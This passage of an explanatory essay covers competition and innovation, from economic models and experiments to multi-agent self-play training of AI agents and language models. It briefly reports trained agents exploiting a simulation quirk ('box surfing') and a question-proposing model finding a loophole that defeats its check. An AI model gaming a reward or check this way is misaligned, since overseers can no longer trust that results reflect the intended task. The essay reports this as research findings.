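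Suppose competition increases and a tied firm's profit, p, falls from 0.5 to 0.1. A tied firm that innovates goes from p to 1, so its gain rises from 0.5 to 0.9. It has more reason to innovate because doing so lets it escape a price war, as in Arrow's argument. A laggard that catches up goes from 0 to p, so its gain falls from 0.5 to 0.1. It has less reason to innovate because catching up only gets it into the price war, as in Schumpeter's argument.

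The hump also depends on how many industries are tied. We assume that one firm in each industry gets a chance to innovate each year. In a tied industry, it can be either firm; otherwise, it is the laggard. The leader has no reason to try, because the model assumes that a laggard automatically picks up the leader's previous technology, so the gap can never exceed one step. A firm can achieve a probability z of success at a cost of z²/2. If it considers only this year's profit and stands to gain g, it maximises zg − z²/2 by choosing z = g. Tied firms therefore succeed with probability 1 − p, and laggards with probability p. We also assume that laggards can copy the leader, which adds 0.3 to their probability of success.

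Let s be the share of industries that are tied. In the long run, as many industries leave the tied state each year as enter it:

s(1 − p) = (1 − s)(p + 0.3), which gives s = (p + 0.3) ÷ 1.3

The best technology in an industry improves only when a tied firm pulls ahead, so the share of industries that advance in a year is:

s(1 − p) = (p + 0.3)(1 − p) ÷ 1.3

| Profit of a tied firm, p | Tied firm's chance of success | Laggard's chance of success | Share of industries tied | Share that advance each year |
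|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no competition) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 0 (full competition) | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Progress is fastest at an intermediate level of competition, p = 0.35. With less competition, firms in most industries are tied but too comfortable to try hard. With more, tied firms try very hard, but most industries consist of a leader with no need to innovate and a laggard with little reason to.

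The peak's position depends on how easy copying is. If copying adds 0.5 to a laggard's chances instead of 0.3, the peak moves to p = 0.25, where competition is fiercer. If copying is impossible, the peak is at p = 0.5, and any increase in competition slows progress. The effect of competition also depends on how far ahead firms look. A patient laggard knows that catching up will give it a chance to break away, and that chance is worth more when competition is fierce. Competition then discourages it less, and may even encourage it. The same model can therefore produce a hump, a rise or a fall, and only evidence can show which describes real industries.

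### Evidence from real industries

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues looked for the hump-shaped relationship between competition and innovation in data on about 300 British manufacturers from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by the firms' American patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by profit margins, treating thinner margins as a sign of more competition. Industries with middling margins had the most patents. *Competition and Innovation* also reports support for two further predictions of the model, that the technological gap between leaders and followers grows with competition and that the hump is steeper in industries where firms are close to each other in technology.

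Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who helped write "Competition and Innovation", shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. That October, the statistician Andrew Gelman reanalysed the paper's data in *Reanalysis of "Competition and Innovation"* (Gelman 2025). He objected, among other things, to its use of a quadratic curve, which has to bend back at some point and so can suggest a downturn even where the benefits of competition merely level off. His model used a more flexible curve that could rise, flatten or fall, and allowed for differences between industries and years in a way better suited to industries with few observations. It still gave a probability of over 99% that innovation rises and then falls as competition increases.

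Even so, Gelman doesn't accept the larger claim about competition and innovation. He doubts that patent counts measure innovation well, and he questions how the researchers selected their data. The curves also explain very little of the variation in patents. And the hump depends heavily on the assumption that every industry follows the same curve, shifted up or down. If each industry has its own curve, the hump might reflect the differences between, say, drug makers and metalworkers more than what would happen to metalworkers if they had more rivals.

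He also notes that the study compares patents with profits in the same year, although research usually takes longer than that to pay off. Cause can run both ways, since an invention may give a firm a large profit margin, which then looks like weak competition.

Later studies from other places have produced conflicting results. Lefouili and Madio's review describes one study of American manufacturers that found slightly less innovation where competition was stronger, and another that found more. In France, the hump appeared among large firms but disappeared when researchers included the many small ones. Another study estimated that adding a fifth carmaker to a market of four would cut each firm's innovation by about 16% but raise the industry's total.

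The effect of competition also depends on the kind of innovation. Among Spanish manufacturers, stronger competition went with more improvements in production methods but fewer new products. Another Spanish study found that competition was good for innovation overall. It suggests that firms that fall behind may innovate to avoid bankruptcy, a risk missing from the simple model, where a laggard earns 0 and carries on. If so, the threat of a serious loss motivates some innovation, as premise 4 of the argument for necessity requires. But the finding is about how much innovation there was, and doesn't show whether there would have been any without the threat.

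### Two experiments in Zurich

In a laboratory, researchers can set the level of competition themselves, so innovation cannot affect it. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, turned the step-by-step model into a computer game for pairs of participants, most of them students. In each round, one of the pair could buy up to an 80% chance of moving up a step. Doubling the chance from 20% to 40% quadrupled the price from 24 points to 96. A participant who was behind got an extra 30 percentage points for free, to represent copying.

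After each round, a leader received 200 points and a laggard nothing. Tied players each received 100 points in the "no competition" version, 50 in the intermediate version and nothing under "full competition". These payoffs correspond to p = 0.5, 0.25 and 0 in the model.

The experiment with 86 participants compared the two extremes. The computer decided at random whether each pair began tied or a step apart, and the researchers analysed only first-round choices, made before skill or luck could affect anyone's position. After each round, the game had a 10% chance of ending for some participants, which made planning ahead worthwhile, and an 80% chance for others.

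| Effect of full competition on investment | Long game | Short game |
|---|---|---|
| Tied players | up 35% (about 10 percentage points) | up 28% (about 6 points) |
| Laggards | down 20% (about 6 points) | down 42% (about 11 points) |

All four differences were statistically significant and match the model's prediction that competition spurs tied firms and discourages laggards. Competition discouraged laggards less in the long game, as expected if they were considering their chance of taking the lead later.

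Money doesn't explain everything the players did. Under full competition in the short game, a laggard who caught up earned nothing that round, and the game would probably end before catching up could earn them anything later. The sensible investment was therefore close to zero, but the figures imply that laggards invested enough to give themselves an average chance of about 15% of catching up. They may have misjudged the game or disliked being behind.

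The other experiment had 118 participants, who played for 50 rounds at each of the three levels of competition. Every pair began tied, and the two players took turns investing. The share of time that pairs spent tied fell by about 5 percentage points with each increase in competition. The leader's average final technology level was 11.7 with no competition, 12.2 with intermediate competition and 13.5 with full competition.

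So overall progress rose with competition throughout, by about 15% in total. The experiments confirm the two opposing effects that could produce an inverted U, but not the inverted U itself, although Lefouili and Madio describe them as confirming it. In this game, competition's encouragement of tied players outweighed its discouragement of laggards. One reason may be that the game was long, at 50 rounds. Early on, laggards one step behind invested most under full competition, and this reversed only towards the end, when they had few rounds left to plan for.

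Neither experiment tests what happens without rivals. "No competition" means only that tied players shared the full 200 points. A player who pulled ahead still took 100 points a round from the other, which is competition in the ordinary sense. The experiments compare milder with fiercer rivalry, and neither has a version in which a player climbs alone for a fixed payment per step.

### Prizes for creative work

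Contests for creative work leave more room for originality than technologies that improve one step at a time, and the number of rivals in them seems to affect the kind of ideas people try as well as their effort. In *Creativity Under Fire*, Gross (2020) studied commercial logo design contests and measured each design's originality from its content. As competition grew stronger, designers became more likely to submit original, untested ideas instead of tweaking their earlier entries. But when competition became very heavy, they stopped investing effort.

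A designer's incentives may explain why originality peaks at a moderate level of competition. If she is well ahead, small refinements are enough to win. Against one strong rival they may not be, so trying something new is worth the risk. Against many strong rivals, even a very good new design will probably lose, so she may as well spend her time on other work. In some versions of the step-by-step model, innovation also peaks at moderate competition, for much the same reason.

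Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021), in *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, tested how the division of prize money affects innovation, using a software contest they ran with the Mexican office of a large biotechnology company. The 184 participants, 93 working alone and the rest in 39 teams, had 54 hours to develop a way to give small clinics and laboratories in Mexico access to good medical equipment. They randomly assigned each person or team to one of two contests. In one, the best entry won $15,000. In the other, the top ten entries split the same sum, from $6,000 for first place down to $600 each for fifth to tenth.

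| Result | One prize | Ten prizes | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who submitted an entry | 33% | 30% | 0.71 |
| Overall rating (higher is better) | 2.74 | 2.43 | 0.23 |
| Novelty rating (higher is better) | 3.21 | 2.61 | 0.04 |

The single prize led to entries that judges ranked about 23% higher for novelty, and it didn't deter people from entering. Graff Zivin and Lyons think it encouraged participants to take risks. A competent version of a familiar idea has a fair chance of a payout when ten entries win something, but is unlikely to come first.

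The evidence is weaker than might be expected from the number of participants, because only 42 individuals and teams submitted entries to be rated. Novelty was one of five rating categories, and the single prize made no clear difference to the other four, which included how well the software worked. The researchers singled out novelty in advance, which makes a chance result less likely, but a finding with a p-value of 0.04 from 42 entries needs to be replicated.

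The paper also reports that teams were about 50% more likely to submit an entry when there was only one prize, but with 39 teams, chance could easily produce that difference. Most participants, including the winner of the $15,000, said they would have preferred several prizes.

Both versions were contests, so this study doesn't show how a contest compares with a salary or a grant either. It does show that the sponsor's choice of reward can shift people towards riskier ideas even when their rivals stay the same. A sponsor who wanted novelty could also try paying a bonus for every entry that the judges rated above a set standard. If the standard was high, this would reward risk in a similar way. One person's bonus also wouldn't stop anyone else from getting one.

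### What competition supplies, and who pays for it

Market competition gives people a reason to look for something better, reveals information about what others want, and moves resources away from firms that do badly. Because it does all three at once, people can easily overlook the possibility that something else could do any one of them.

Of the things competition provides, incentives are the easiest to supply without it. In the Zurich game, a tied player under full competition gained 200 points a round by moving ahead. The experimenters could have offered a lone player the same 200 points for the same step, much as a piece rate can replace a contest in Lazear and Rosen's model. But a sponsor can pay per step only if it can recognise a step, and recognising one in a new consumer product may require a market.

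The information that competition produces is harder to replace. Hayek's argument is strongest where the useful facts are local and short-lived, and the people who hold them couldn't write them down. But even there, the facts come to light because many people can act on different guesses, offer things for sale and see whether anyone buys. Rival firms are one way to get this variety, with the advantage that nobody needs a superior's permission to try. To get the same variety, a single organisation would have to tolerate experiments that its managers thought foolish.

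A company that drops a failed product has selected against it without going bankrupt. But people tend to protect their own projects. An outside market forces the decision, because customers who have stopped buying a product won't start again just because its manager wants to keep it. A company or government that wanted to select without rivals would need some other way to make itself end failed projects.

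Market competition also has drawbacks that are absent when an engineer compares ten models, such as duplicated work. If two firms each run a laboratory with a 50% chance of finding the same drug, there is a 75% chance that at least one succeeds, but also a 25% chance that both do, and the second discovery then adds little except a lower price. Economists who model mergers disagree about what would happen if the laboratories had a single owner. In the models that Lefouili and Madio review, an owner who keeps both laboratories open spends less on research than two rivals would, because one laboratory's success would reduce the other's sales. But if each extra dollar spent on one laboratory is nearly as productive as the last, the owner may close one and spend everything on the other, which can raise the chance of finding the drug. Firms that pool their research can avoid some duplication without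 merging.

The greater harm is to people whose firms lose. Witt points out that someone else's invention can destroy the value of an investment or a skill that took years to acquire, and that nobody sells insurance against inventions that don't exist yet. He thinks this is one reason voters in many democracies support unemployment benefits and other transfers while still wanting markets to innovate.

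According to Premise 4, the search works partly because of losses like these. The Spanish evidence on bankruptcy gives this some support. But the players in Zurich worked harder under full competition although they had little to lose. The researchers gave them thousands of points at the start to cover any losses, and they went home with about 40 to 45 Swiss francs on average. The software teams risked a weekend's work. These small stakes were enough to change how hard people tried, and perhaps how boldly, but they were much smaller than the years of work a firm may put into a new drug.

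Witt accepts that, across an economy as a whole, the gains from innovation usually exceed the losses when real firms fail. But he adds that incomes may take a long time to rise for everyone, and the rise will come too late for some of the people who lost out.

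## Opponents as a source of new problems

A sponsor can reward improvement without a contest, and an evaluator can score designs without pitting them against each other. Under Premise 3, rivals also keep supplying new problems. The engineer with her model bridges will eventually settle on a design for her site, and she then has nothing left to work on unless someone asks her for a longer span.

Leibo and colleagues, who made this point with a solitary Go player, also worried about a shortage of problems in their own field, which they call the "problem problem". Researchers had been training agents in simulated worlds, where the agents walked through mazes or foraged for food. An agent could learn only so much from each world, and then somebody had to build another, a job much like designing a video game. Leibo and colleagues doubt that people can keep inventing problems fast enough, though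 they don't deny that people can invent them without rivals.

Nobody designed the environments in which life evolved. On one account, living things set problems for one another by changing the surroundings that others must adapt to. For example, early photosynthesising microbes released most of the oxygen in the atmosphere, which gave later organisms a new way to live. Those microbes weren't rivals of the animals that came long after them, so one party can set another a problem without competing with it.

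Changing surroundings also help with an old difficulty in machine learning, which is how a learner should divide its time between exploiting (repeating whatever has worked best so far) and exploring (trying something else in case it works better). In a world that never changes, an agent that only exploits ends up doing the same thing forever. But suppose a firm always builds whichever kind of bridge earned it the most last year. It builds arches until a rival sells arches more cheaply. Cable bridges then earn it the most, so it learns to build those, and it has explored without deciding to experiment. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation".

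A tax on stone could push the firm away from arches just as well as a cheaper rival could, but the tax would change the firm's best option only once. Two rivals can keep changing each other's best option as long as each can find a response to the other.

### A round of self-play

Self-play turns this into a training method. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, used it to train language models on simple text games. A round of their training goes like this:

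1. The program picks a game, such as noughts and crosses, and one language model plays both sides. An instruction at each turn tells it which player it is.
2. The model writes out some reasoning and a move, and the sides alternate until the game ends. The winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw.
3. The program subtracts from each reward the average that the same player, first or second, has been earning in that game.
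4. It adjusts the model so that the reasoning and moves behind above-average results become more likely, and those behind below-average results become less likely.
5. The adjusted model plays both sides of the next game.

Subtracting the average reward matters because moving first is an advantage in noughts and crosses. If the first player wins 70% of games and loses the rest, its average reward is 0.4, so a win counts for 0.6 and a loss for −1.4. When Liu and colleagues left this step out, the models gradually stopped reasoning. The text they wrote before each move shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and their scores on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

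The same arithmetic shows why the opponent should be about as good as the learner. A model that wins 99% of its games averages 0.98, so each further win counts for only 0.02. A model that always loses averages −1, so every result equals the average and it learns nothing. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, point out that an untrained agent would probably not improve by practising against a grandmaster, because it would never win and so never get a reward to learn from. Against another beginner, it can find something that works by chance.

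Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain the problem of weak opponents with the Elo formula, which chess players use for their ratings. It gives the chance of winning as:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d))

Here d is the difference in skill, on a suitable scale. A small gain in skill raises P by about P × (1 − P) times the gain. That factor is 0.25 in an even match and about 0.01 when P is 99%. So an improvement that adds 2.5 percentage points to the learner's chances in an even match adds only 0.1 points against the weak opponent, where it would take about 25 times as many games to notice.

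In self-play the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner. Liu and colleagues had their model play a copy of itself from 16 training steps earlier, and it won 52.3% of games early in training and 50.9% near the end. A model trained against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%. Self-play is useful for learning because the win rate stays near 50%, but this also means that the win rate can't show whether the model is improving, so researchers need an outside test.

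### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated game of hide-and-seek that produced a long sequence of new problems. One to three hiders and one to three seekers move around a space with walls, boxes and ramps. They can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. The seekers can't move for the first 40% of each game, while the hiders prepare. After that, each hider gets a reward of 1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. Neither team gets a reward for touching a box or a ramp.

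| Phase | New strategy | Games played before it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | – |
| 2 | Hiders build a fort from boxes and lock it | about 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to jump into the fort | about 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there | about 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" the box to the fort | about 380 million |
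| 6 | Hiders lock every box before building | later still |

The researchers had expected the sequence to end with phase 4. Surfing depends on a quirk of the simulation that lets an agent standing on a box grab it and push itself and the box along together.

This is good evidence that opponents can keep setting each other problems that nobody planned. To test whether agents would do as well without opponents, Baker and colleagues rewarded some for reaching situations they had rarely seen before. When the program counted only the positions of the boxes, the agents explored widely and moved the boxes a lot. When it counted everything the agents could observe, such as the speed and angle of each object, they found so many new situations that they mostly left the boxes alone. Without opponents, the agents needed a person to tell them what kind of novelty was interesting, which the hiders and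 seekers had learned from each other.

Rewarding novelty is only one substitute for a rival. Another is a series of tasks set by a person, such as blocking a doorway and then dealing with a ramp, which Baker and colleagues didn't try. The problems that opponents created for each other also depended on their environment. A hider can't learn to lock ramps in a world without them, and fewer of the phases appeared when the researchers varied the rooms and objects less from game to game. The researchers also accept that the number of possible strategies in this world is limited and that the agents probably won't get past the sixth phase.

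The agents' skills were also hard to reuse. The researchers gave them five new tasks in the same world. Agents that had played hide-and-seek did slightly better than newly trained ones on three of the tasks, but they were slower to learn to build a shelter around a cylinder, even though hiders do something similar in the game.

### Going round in circles

The hiders and seekers built each strategy on the last, but opponents don't always help each other improve. Suppose an agent learns rock-paper-scissors by self-play, and each new version trains only against the one before it.

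| Version | Plays | Against the previous version | Against version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | – | – |
| 2 | Paper | Wins | Wins |
| 3 | Scissors | Wins | Loses |
| 4 | Rock | Wins | Draws |

Each version beats the one before it, but version 4 is the same as version 1, so the agent keeps facing the same problems. Balduzzi and colleagues attribute this to an assumption behind self-play that an agent that beats the latest version will also beat all the earlier ones.

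According to *Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 overview of the field, self-play provably reaches a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games where both players see everything, such as chess. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In the equilibrium for rock-paper-scissors, each player chooses at random, with equal odds for each option. When players move at the same time or hide information, as in poker, self-play may circle around the equilibrium without settling on it, and the policy it produces at any point may be easy to beat.

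An agent can also go in circles because it forgets. If it no longer meets an old strategy, it may lose the ability to beat it, and the strategy can then become a problem again. But forgetting sometimes does no harm. Leibo and colleagues describe how AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by self-play, rediscovered several standard move sequences used by human experts and later dropped some of them in favour of new variations.

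Two agents that train together for a long time may also specialize in playing each other. In OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play*, simulated sumo wrestlers learned to tackle, duck and feint, but their policies were so specific to the opponents they had trained with that they failed against different ones. The researchers fixed this by making each wrestler face several opponents, including some from earlier in training.

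### Keeping the old opponents

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced a general version of this remedy, called policy-space response oracles. The program stores every policy it trains. In each round, it plays the stored policies against one another and records the average results in a table. It then uses the table to choose a mixture of opponents and trains a new policy to do well against that mixture.

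Suppose the pool for rock-paper-scissors starts with only rock. The program trains a policy to beat rock and gets paper. Between rock and paper, the best choice is always paper, so the program trains against paper and gets scissors. Now the pool has all three, and the best mixture is a third of each. Nothing beats that mixture, so the search stops, whereas ordinary self-play would have gone back to rock.

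The program had to find every possible strategy before it could stop, which is easy when there are only three. In larger games it may have to stop early. The table also grows quickly. With 100 policies per player, the table has 10,000 entries for two players and a million for three. The best mixture may also leave out some stored policies, so new policies get no practice against them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore give every stored policy at least a small chance of being the opponent.

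In a game full of cycles, there may be no best agent to find. Balduzzi and colleagues suggest instead building a pool of agents that covers all the effective ways to play. They want variety that changes results, not "agents that lose in new and surprising ways". They tested their method on Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player divides a limited number of troops among several battlefields, and every division loses to some other. Methods that trained against a pool did much better than ordinary self-play. Their method, which encourages each agent to build on its strengths and ignore its weaknesses, did best.

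The evolved Core War programs became better all-rounders for a similar reason, since each new one had to face all the earlier champions. In both cases the old opponents are stored files that the program uses as a test, and they no longer need to gain or lose anything.

The best-known pool is the league that DeepMind built to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the war game StarCraft II. The league's main agents are trained to beat every other agent. Other agents, called exploiters, are trained to find the main agents' weaknesses and don't have to do well against the rest of the league. DeepMind (2019) compares them to friends who help a player practise by using the strategies that trouble her most, and concludes that "playing to win is insufficient". *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that simple self-play could not find the new strategies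 AlphaStar needed, because the game has so many cycles of strategy and counter-strategy, and that AlphaStar finished above 99.8% of officially ranked human players.

An exploiter plays against the main agent, but DeepMind included it to help the main agent improve. An inspector who looks for flaws in an engineer's bridge design has a similar role, since she tests it as hard as any rival would but isn't bidding for the contract.

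### Spinning tops

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) examines how large such a pool has to be. They suggest that most games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height is skill and the width at each height is the number of different styles that beat one another in cycles. The top is wide at middling skill levels. It narrows at high levels because only a few ways of playing are any good against strong players, and at the lowest levels because there are few ways to lose to everybody.

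They proved that the cycles in the middle can be enormous. Players could use their opening moves as a code to identify themselves, then win or lose on purpose according to a list. The list can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one long cycle. Noughts and crosses allows a list of 47 such strategies, and Go allows a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. No sensible person would play like this, but the proof shows how many ways a learning program could cycle through strategies without getting better.

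The proof doesn't show that the spinning top gets narrower, so the researchers tested this in nine real games. For a typical game, they collected about 1,000 computer players of different strengths and recorded who beat whom. All nine games had the expected shape. Colonel Blotto, a game outside that group, didn't, because the number of strategies a player has to mix keeps growing with skill. Since the researchers could test only a tiny sample of the possible strategies, the spinning top is still a hypothesis about the full games.

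They also simulated learning with pools of different sizes. The program started with the weakest players and repeatedly replaced the oldest one with a player that beat the pool on average. With a small pool, it kept cycling among the same kinds of players in every game. Once the pool passed a certain size, which depended on the game, it reached the best players almost every time. A learner that starts out fairly skilled needs a smaller pool because there are fewer styles to cover at higher skill levels.

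This helps anyone who wants a strong player, but it counts against the idea that rivals never run out of new problems to pose, because few styles of play remain near the tip. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues cite the result as evidence that arms races alone can produce only limited innovation. They think innovations will keep building on one another only outside two-player zero-sum games, where agents can also form relationships, learn from each other and act as members of larger groups. That conclusion is partly a hope, since they also say that current multi-agent programs don't manage it.

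Crowding is another kind of competition that can make an old solution less effective. Leibo and colleagues describe a method in which successful groups of agents grow and so have to share food among more members. This makes their strategy less rewarding and pushes some of them to try another. The method got agents out of local optima where leading single-agent training methods stayed stuck. But Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues note that this pressure often can't lead agents to solutions that require cooperation. A search driven by competition may therefore miss some good policies however long it runs.

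### Problems from inside a group

Members of a group also create problems for one another. Leibo and colleagues distinguish challenges from outside a group, such as a rival's new strategy, from challenges within it, which arise when members compete or fail to coordinate.

In a village that shares a fishery, each family gains by catching more, but if every family does so, the fish run out. The village can make a rule that limits the catch, but somebody has to enforce it. Everyone would prefer a neighbour to do that, so the village has a new social dilemma. If it hires wardens, it has to make sure that they don't take bribes. Each solution leads to another problem, and the village may have to invent councils, courts and elections. Leibo and colleagues hypothesize that a sequence like this could go on getting more complex, but they haven't observed a long one in simulation.

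The village shows that an autocurriculum doesn't need an outside enemy, but it isn't a clear case of learning without competition. The families have a common interest, but they are also rivals, and the first problem arose because one family's catch reduces what the others can get.

Failures of coordination are a cleaner example, because they can happen even when everyone wants the same thing. The hiders in hide-and-seek share a reward, so they have no reason to work against each other. But when one hider learns to carry a box to the fort, the others have to learn to bring different boxes. Teams learned to divide the work. Before the seekers could move, teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider did, and teams of three locked 36% more. Such problems tend to stop arising once the team has agreed who does what, but in hide-and-seek new ones kept arising because the seekers kept changing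 what the hiders had to build.

### Games as training for language models

Researchers can measure what opponents add by training language models on games and testing them on unrelated problems. Liu and colleagues trained models by self-play on noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a negotiation game, then tested them on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, rose from 34.0 to 44.5. A second copy, trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model, reached 39.7. Other models gained less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 23.9 to 25.9 with self-play and to 25.0 with imitation.

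The researchers also tried opponents that didn't learn. Training against a player that moved at random made the model's performance collapse. Against Gemini or another fixed language model, the model improved for a while, then levelled off once it had found ways to exploit that opponent.

This is strong evidence against practising with a fixed opponent, but it doesn't show that rivalry caused the gains. The random player and Gemini were rivals too, since they lost every game the model won. Self-play differed in that the opponent kept pace with the learner.

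Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended this approach in *GAMESMITH* and compared it with training that involved no games. They began with the same three games and had a language model invent 26 more. A separate model then wrote its own version of each game from the same rules, and the researchers threw out any game whose two versions gave different results.

Training had two stages. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, played the games against itself, and the smaller model learned to imitate its reasoning and moves, which is called distillation. Then the smaller model played against itself. For comparison, other copies learned from the same larger model's answers to logic puzzles, mathematics problems and similar questions, with the same amount of text. These are the average scores on 13 reasoning benchmarks:

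| Model | Before training | After imitating non-game answers | After imitating games | After imitating games, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

The smallest Qwen model gained 19.4 points in total. Imitating answers to ordinary problems would have produced 15.3 of those points, nearly four-fifths. Games added 1.7 points and self-play added 2.4. The Mistral model did clearly worse with games than with ordinary problems, even after self-play.

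Even the 2.4 points may not be due to having an opponent. The copies that imitated non-game answers got no second stage of training, and might also have improved by practising on problems whose answers a program could check. The gain also depended on Li and colleagues' new way of estimating the average reward that the program subtracts from each result. When they used the older method from *SPIRAL* on the same games, self-play added only 0.2 points.

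Games do have a practical advantage, because their rules determine who won, whereas the non-game problems came from eight collections with answers that people had supplied. The smallest Qwen model also scored higher in mathematics after imitating games (45.7) than after imitating the non-game material (40.6), even though over 40% of that material was competition mathematics.

Variety seems to have mattered more than the amount of play. With the number of recorded games held constant, the same model averaged 59.1 when the recordings came from 4 families of games and 63.5 when they came from 23. With all 29 families, it had almost stopped improving after about 1,000 recorded games. An opponent can set new problems within a game, but the new games came from a language model that wasn't playing against anyone. It did the work that Leibo and colleagues had thought too laborious for people to keep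 up.

### A problem-setter who isn't simply an enemy

A program can also learn to set problems for another program to solve. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) used one language model as both a proposer, which writes questions, and a solver, which tries to answer them with a search engine. The proposer starts from a known answer, such as a person's name, searches for facts about it, and writes a question that leads to it. The solver tries the question several times and gets a reward of 1 for each correct attempt. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate. If the solver is right in three of five attempts, the proposer gets 0.4.

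This is a zero-sum game that the proposer could easily win by asking questions that have no answer. To prevent this, the researchers had the program discard any question that the solver couldn't answer, without searching, from the documents the proposer had found. The proposer has to make questions that are hard to research but that the solver can answer once it has the right evidence, so the two roles have to cooperate as well as compete.

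The proposer still found a loophole. After reading documents about five people, it could write a question about which of them was born first, without naming them. Only someone with the five documents could answer it. Mixing a few irrelevant documents into the check made this trick less likely to work.

Lu and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with parts of the method missing. The scores are averages over seven question-answering benchmarks. The score for training without the check combines the two group averages they reported.

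| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 41.5 |
| Only the proposer learns | 41.7 |
| Only the solver learns | 44.2 |
| Both learn, without the check | about 42.2 |
| Both learn, with the check | 49.5 |

When only the solver learned, it soon got about 90% of the questions right. Its scores on some outside tests then began to fall, because it was fitting itself to a proposer that never changed. When both learned, competition made the questions harder as the solver improved. But nearly all of the benefit disappeared without the check, the cooperative part of the process, which made sure that the questions were worth answering.

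The experiment doesn't show that the proposer had to gain from the solver's failures. It compares a proposer that learns to defeat the solver with one that doesn't learn at all, but doesn't test one that learns to help. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues mention agents that choose their own goals according to where they are making the most progress, so the difficulty adjusts without an opponent. A proposer could similarly be rewarded most for questions that the solver got right half the time. It would still have to keep up with the solver, but would get nothing for an impossible question. It might, however, learn to ask questions that the solver could only guess at, with even odds of being right.

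## Keeping the losses of competition inside a simulation

According to premise 4 of the argument for necessity, rivalry works only if the losers lose something that matters to them. Self-play in games is a counterexample. AlphaStar's league produced a player stronger than nearly all humans, and nobody was worse off when one of its agents lost. It is not yet known how many useful searches people can move into a simulation in the same way.

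In a market, the pain of losing keeps people from ignoring a bad result. A training program adjusts the policy automatically after a defeat, so it needs a record of who lost but doesn't need the loss to be painful.

### Who pays for a failed variant

Confining competition to a simulation may provide the benefits of rivalry without its victims. Simulated contestants compete to find a good policy, the program overwrites the numbers that determined how the losers played, and people use only the finished policy in the real world.

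| Search | A variant that fails | What happens to it | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | An antelope born with weak legs | It dies early or leaves few young | The antelope and its young |
| Market | A firm whose bridges don't sell | It shrinks or closes | Owners, lenders and staff |
| Self-play | A way of playing that loses | The program overwrites it | Whoever pays for the computer |

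In evolution and in markets, trying a variant means using it. A firm finds out whether its bridge will sell by offering it to real customers, with real money at stake. Running the competition in a simulation separates trying from using, so nearly all the failures happen before anyone relies on the result.

The table is based on the assumption that nothing inside the computer can be harmed. Brian Tomasik disputed this in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014). He argued that even the simple agents of that time had a very small but nonzero moral importance, because their reward learning resembles that of animal brains. If he is right, a search with billions of simulated failures does harm that the table leaves out, and the harm could grow as the agents become more complex.

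### 1.6 billion kilometres of practice

Driving is a good test of whether losses can be kept inside a simulation, because nobody could let a beginner learn it by trial and error on public roads. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy at Apple in a simulator called Gigaflow. The simulated road users covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving. A single machine with eight graphics processors produced 42 years of experience per hour and finished in under ten days. The whole run cost under $8,000, or less than $5 per million km. The training used no recordings of human drivers.

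Gigaflow is fast because it leaves out most of what a driver sees. It uses no images, represents vehicles as rectangles with a position, a direction and a speed, and builds roads from small four-sided tiles. It runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. It has only eight maps, with 136 km of road in total, but it stretches, skews and mirrors them for variety.

One neural network controls every road user, from pedestrians to large vehicles. Every 0.3 seconds, it chooses one of 12 combinations of changes in forward and sideways acceleration for each. Its inputs include the road user's own speed and route, the nearby road edges and traffic lights, and the positions and speeds of up to 20 others, but not where those others are going.

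Each road user earns reward for reaching points along its route, making progress, and staying centred in and aligned with its lane. It loses reward for hitting something, with a larger penalty at higher speed, and for leaving the road, reversing, accelerating or braking uncomfortably, or crossing a stop line on red. It also receives a small penalty for each moment that passes. The researchers switched this penalty off for stationary vehicles, which made them more willing to wait at lights and junctions.

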